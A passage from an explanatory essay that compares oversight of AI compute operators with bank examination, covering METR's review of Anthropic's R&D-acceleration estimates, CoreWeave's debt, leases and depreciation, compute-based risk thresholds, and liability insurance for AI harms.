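The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company had said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor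 of 1.97.

This mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for such acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it inferred too much from a small staff survey. An examiner who regrades a bank's loans does much the same thing, working from the bank's facts but with less at stake, and so may read them differently.

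The public can't repeat METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

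Bank regulators don't publish their examination reports on individual banks, so depositors see even less of the evidence than METR's readers did. But a bank examiner can open any file and order the bank to correct what is wrong. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and it couldn't make the company change anything.

METR also wasn't trying to establish whether Anthropic had declared every training run. To do that, an examiner would need to check the developer's chip-hours against outside records, as described earlier. An examiner with a bank examiner's legal powers could then ask the developer's engineers to explain any chip-hours still unaccounted for, and read the code of the jobs that had used them.

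## Could an operator's risk be summed up in a capital ratio?

A capital ratio could largely sum up an operator's risk of bankruptcy. An operator that borrows to buy chips can fail much as a bank does, when its assets turn out to be worth less than its debts. A ratio for harmful use is much harder to build. It would need a common unit for different workloads, weights based on past losses, and a buffer that covers the damage. Nobody has a good version of any of these yet.

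### Debt, leases and one very large customer

CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, is publicly traded, so it must publish detailed accounts. An examiner could learn a lot from its *2025 Annual Report* before questioning the company.

| Item | Figure for 2025 | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology equipment, at cost | $20.9bn | How long customers will pay to use it |
| Debt | $21.6bn, of which $6.7bn falls due in 2026 | Whether lenders will renew it |
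| Leases that have not started | $38.5bn of future payments | Whether customers will need the buildings |
| Largest customer | Microsoft, 67% of revenue | What happens when its contracts end |

About $9.7bn of the debt is loans for buying computing equipment. If CoreWeave doesn't repay them, the lenders have first claim on nearly everything its borrowing subsidiaries own. The lenders have in effect set their own capital rule by capping each loan at a percentage based on the cost of the servers and requiring CoreWeave to keep some cash in reserve. Under some of the loans, customers' payments must cover running costs and debt before CoreWeave can spend the rest.

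A bank examiner would probably worry most about Microsoft. A US national bank generally can't lend one borrower more than 15% of its capital, so the example bank, with $5m of capital, could lend the restaurant $600,000 but not $800,000. Share of revenue is a different measure, but it also shows how much depends on one company. CoreWeave has since become less dependent on its largest customer. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that this customer supplied 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026, and that the figure at Nebius, a competitor, was 33%.

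Suppose an operator has revenue of $400m a year and spends $200m on running costs and interest, leaving $200m to repay debt. If it loses a customer that supplies 30% of its revenue and can't cut its costs, it has $80m left. If the customer supplied 67%, the operator would be $68m short of covering its running costs and interest. A capital ratio wouldn't show this risk, because the operator's equity (its assets minus its debts) is the same the day before the customer leaves and the day after. The examiner would have to look at large customers separately, as bank examiners do with large borrowers.

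Operators usually identify big customers in their accounts by letter, and CoreWeave warns that the same letter may refer to different companies in different reports. An examiner could ask the operator for the customers' names.

Most of CoreWeave's committed customers sign "take-or-pay" contracts, usually for one to six years, and must pay whether or not they use the chips. Meta has committed up to $14.2bn through 2031 on these terms, and OpenAI up to $6.5bn. An examiner could grade each commitment like a loan, using the contract and the customer's accounts and payment record. For credit risk, then, an operator has something close to a loan file, although the file needn't contain anything about what the chips are computing.

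Some customers also in effect lend to the operator by paying in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that customers advanced CoreWeave $2.1bn in the third quarter and that $9bn of prepayments are expected. A customer that has paid for next year's computing could lose money if the operator failed this year. That makes it more like a bank depositor, but without deposit insurance or the right to withdraw the money on demand.

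The leases are easy to miss because a balance sheet leaves out those that haven't started. The $38.5bn in the table doesn't include another site, which will cost CoreWeave between $13.5bn and $14.4bn over 16 years. CoreWeave will pay rent on the new buildings for five to seventeen years, but its customer contracts last five years on average. An examiner who used only the balance sheet to calculate a ratio would miss the years in which CoreWeave owes rent but has no customers committed to paying CoreWeave.

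CoreWeave also disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning the controls might not catch a serious error in its accounts. An examiner therefore has good reason to count some chips and confirm some invoices with customers, even when the only question is whether the company can pay its debts.

The accounts also go out of date quickly. CoreWeave's property and equipment, after depreciation, grew from $30.6bn in December 2025 to $46.7bn by summer 2026, according to Fortune (2026). To pay for this growth, the company raised more than $10bn of unsecured debt and convertible bonds, along with a $3.1bn loan backed by its computing equipment (CoreWeave, 2026). In the third quarter it spent $846m on net interest, or 23% of its revenue, and lost $709m, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It has ruled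 out new unsecured debt for now, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). But it has about $132.5bn of future business under contract, so an examiner couldn't conclude from one quarter's loss that it was failing.

### How long does a chip last?

A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. The yearly share, called depreciation, reduces both the machine's value in the accounts and the company's profit. CoreWeave assumes its computing equipment lasts six years, though until 2023 it assumed five.

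Suppose an operator buys $1.2bn of chips and servers with $300m of its owners' money and $900m of debt. Each year it has $200m left after running costs and interest, which it uses to repay the debt. If it depreciates the hardware over six years, depreciation is $200m a year and it breaks even. If it uses four years instead, depreciation is $300m a year and it loses $100m a year.

| | Six-year life | Four-year life | Six years, cut to four after year two |
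| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly depreciation, years 1–2 | $200m | $300m | $200m |
| Yearly depreciation, years 3–4 | $200m | $300m | $400m |
| Equity after year 2 | $300m | $100m | $300m |
| Equity after year 4 | $300m | –$100m | –$100m |

After four years the operator still owes $100m. Its accounts value the chips at $400m if it assumed a six-year life, but at nothing if it assumed four years, which makes the operator look insolvent. The cash it has received and the debt it has repaid are the same either way. It can easily repay the last $100m if customers will pay enough for five-year-old chips, but not if newer chips have made the old ones worthless.

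The last column is awkward for an examiner because US accounting rules apply a new estimate of a machine's life only to future years. The operator's equity after year two is therefore still $300m, and the extra cost appears in years three and four. The operator would have to write the chips down sooner only if it no longer expected to earn back their book value.

Writing off $20.9bn of equipment at CoreWeave would cost about $3.5bn a year over six years, or $5.2bn a year over four. The $1.7bn difference is about a third of the company's 2025 revenue. Fortune reports that some investors fear newer chips will quickly reduce the value of the ones CoreWeave owns. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, replies in his letter to shareholders that Nvidia's Ampere chips, from 2020, will keep running alongside the latest ones. That may well be true, but old chips can earn very little rent even when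 they work perfectly.

An examiner could test the six-year assumption by looking at what customers pay when they renew contracts for older chips, what those chips sell for second-hand, and how often they break. A regulator could also make every operator use the same lifetime when calculating its ratio. That lifetime might be wrong, but an operator couldn't improve its ratio by choosing a longer one.

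### Operations measure size, not harm

A bank can add a mortgage to a business loan because it measures both in dollars. For computing jobs, the obvious unit is the operation, which an examiner can estimate from chips, speed and time. The customer in the earlier example used about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and suppose it was training a weather model. Meanwhile, a criminal uses an existing model with 10 billion weights to write a million fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each. A model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce a token, so the total is

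2 × 10 billion × 300 × 1 million = 6 × 10^18 operations.

One chip running at a tenth of its peak speed could produce the emails in about 17 hours. The weather model took five million times as many operations. To count the emails as equally risky, an examiner would have to weight them five million times as heavily, whereas risk weights for banks normally run from 0% to 1,250%.

This example is in one way an unfair test of compute thresholds, because their supporters intend them for the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But even for advanced models, ability is becoming less closely tied to computing.

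One reason is that developers need less computing each year to train a model of a given ability. If the amount halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030. Developers can also start from a finished model. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, and that developers can reach similar abilities with less computing by training a new model on an existing one's answers. A ratio based on operations would give little weight to fine-tuning, even if it was what made the model dangerous.

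A developer can also use more computing at inference, when the model answers. The model can reason at length before it replies, or attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which this reduces the training needed for some ability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. It also compares existing thresholds and reports that all of them count training and none imposes duties on inference.

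This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computing per answer, and that researchers need considerable time to get past such limits. It suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would close part of the gap, but an examiner would then need to know how a developer had trained each model after the initial stage, which is hard to determine from power readings.

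An examiner could count inference as well as training, but then a popular, low-risk service such as a homework helper might outweigh everything else the operator runs. Ansari quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the relationship between computing and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Bank regulators revise their risk weights too, but the weight for computing might need much larger revisions than the weight for a mortgage, because a better way of using the same computing could make it many times riskier.

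### No record of losses

A bank can check its estimates of loss against past defaults. If 3% of restaurants default in a year and the bank recovers 60% of what they owe, it loses 1.2% of the money it lent to restaurants.

An examiner would have very little data for checking estimates of the worst risks from AI. Suppose developers have trained 100 very large models and none has caused a disaster. The formula used earlier for sampling chips applies here. If each model had a 3% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. So the clean record is good evidence against a risk of 10% per model, but not against 2%. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, an examiner would need a clean record of about 30,000 models.

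Even that calculation assumes that each model is about as risky as the last, although developers are trying to make each one more capable. It also assumes that any disaster earlier models will cause has already happened. A bank usually learns of a default within months of a missed payment, but a stolen model might go unused for years before it caused harm.

Ordinary harms such as fraud and hacking are common enough to count. But while a bank always knows which borrower failed to pay, investigators seldom know which machines a criminal used. A person who loses $5,000 to a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it, let alone which operator rented out the chip it ran on.

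Operators' accounts don't fill the gap. CoreWeave promises to cover certain losses for its customers, mainly from claims that it has infringed someone's intellectual property, and it gives some large customers broader promises. It says it can't determine the most it might have to pay, partly because of its "limited history" of such claims. It had received no material ones by the end of 2025. An operator that can't estimate its maximum losses under contracts it wrote itself would have even more trouble estimating the harm its customers might do to third parties.

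Governments could start building a record now. When police trace a crime to rented chips, the operator could report the type of job, the size of the rental and the cost to the victims. Invoices would show the total chip-hours rented, for comparison with the crimes. After several years, an examiner might be able to say whether small anonymous rentals led to more fraud than large ones. US banks took about that long to build useful databases of business-loan defaults, even though they started with plenty of defaults. For rare disasters, regulators would have to set the weights using expert judgment, and experts disagree widely about those risks.

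### Whose money absorbs the loss?

A bank's capital absorbs the bank's own losses. But when a customer uses rented chips to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, and the operator may lose nothing. Requiring the operator to hold more capital wouldn't help the patients unless the law also made the operator pay them.

Even then, the capital might not reach the victims. Suppose a court orders the operator with $300m of equity to pay $2bn to victims of a cyberattack. The operator goes bankrupt, and lenders who took its chips as collateral are repaid first from the sale of those chips. The victims share what is left with everyone else the operator owes. The operator's equity was largely invested in chips, which might sell for much less in a hurry.

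Liability insurance is the nearest substitute for capital because the insurer pays the victims. It could also improve the checks on operators, because an insurer, unlike a government examiner, loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. That gives it a reason to ask how an operator identifies its customers, and it can charge careless operators more.

But the insurer also lacks a record of losses. If the chance of a $1bn claim is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected annual cost is $1m. If the insurer knows only that the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected cost could be from $100,000 to $10m. It would probably charge a price near the top of that range, cap the payout, or refuse to sell the policy.

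The most harmful attacks are the hardest to insure. An insurer can cover thousands of houses against fire because they seldom burn down together, but one AI-written computer worm could produce claims from thousands of companies on the same day. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies. An operator's policy might therefore not pay victims of the attacks that governments fear most.

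Nuclear power is a better model than ordinary business insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large American reactor must buy about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes, up to a total of about $16bn, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. A similar pool could suit compute operators because there are few large ones, and each would have a reason to complain about a careless competitor. After a reactor accident, the reactor's owner is obvious, but a compute pool would need a way to pay victims when nobody could establish whose chips an attacker had rented, or when the attacker had used several operators.

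A legislature would also have to decide who should carry the insurance. The operator is easy to find and supplies the machines, but the AI developer knows more about its model and can do more to make it safe. If only operators had to insure, a developer might take more risks at their expense. Operators could pass the cost on through their prices, but they would need to know which developers were risky.

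### Jobs that end before the report arrives

Window dressing aside, a quarterly capital ratio works reasonably well because most of a bank's loans last much longer than a quarter.

A computing job can easily start and finish in that time. If a customer trains a model from April 5 to April 25, the chips it used may be idle or serving a chatbot on June 30. The operator could report total chip-hours for the quarter instead of a figure for the last day. That total would include the training run, but the examiner would receive it after the customer had the model.

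Loans and models also differ in when the danger ends. The bank can't lose any more money on the restaurant's loan once it is repaid, but the danger from a model may only begin when its developer finishes training it. The developer can then copy the model to a different operator, which might see only ordinary inference. It isn't obvious which operator's ratio should include the risk. If both count it, the total is too high, and if the first stops counting it when the developer leaves, a dangerous model could disappear from its figures while still in use elsewhere.

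The usual remedy for a low ratio is too slow as well. An undercapitalized bank has 45 days to submit a plan, and in that time the customer with 10,000 chips could complete half of its 90-day training run.

More frequent reports would help up to a point. Operators already collect telemetry by the second, so an examiner could receive a new figure every day or even every minute. But the useful response to a worrying figure would be to question the customer or stop the job, which an operator can do without calculating a ratio. Quarterly reports are much better suited to the operator's debts, which fall due on dates known years in advance.

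### Aren't bank weights crude too?

The first international capital standard, in 1988, gave nearly every business loan a risk weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a struggling restaurant or one of the largest companies in the world. No one thought the two were equally risky, but the standard was still useful because it gave banks in different countries a common minimum and made it harder for them to grow on very little capital. Large banks' own risk estimates still differ, so if regulators had waited for accurate weights, they would still have no standard.

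Bank rules include a charge similar to one an operator might face. International standards require banks to hold capital for "operational risk", which includes fraud, computer failures and legal penalties such as TD Bank's money-laundering fine. The amount depends largely on a bank's income, so calculating it doesn't require judging each customer's honesty. By the same reasoning, a regulator could require operators to hold a set amount of capital or insurance for each 10^25 operations they supply, with a discount for customers whose models had passed independent tests.

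This is a good argument for starting with rough numbers, and it would justify using size to decide which operators must carry insurance and how much. But the resulting ratio still wouldn't measure harm. The operational-risk charge helps a bank survive its own fines, but gives nothing to the victims of the drug dealers who used its accounts. Similarly, an excellent ratio would show only that an operator was well prepared to pay a penalty after a disaster.

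Crude weights also work better when people agree on how to rank the risks, as the banks in the Basel Committee's exercise mostly did. With AI workloads, informed people could disagree about whether a large weather model is riskier than a small model fine-tuned to find security flaws. A charge based on the wrong ranking can do harm. Before 2008, banks bought large amounts of mortgage-backed securities partly because the rules gave those with high credit ratings a low weight, and many turned out to be far riskier than their weight implied. A charge on large training runs would similarly encourage developers to do more of their computing when models answer queries, which current thresholds don't count.

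A ratio is also less necessary for compute operators than for banks, which need one because nobody can keep thousands of loans in mind at once. An operator may have only a few very large customers, and an examiner with the legal power to question them would learn more from their answers than from any weighted average of their workloads.
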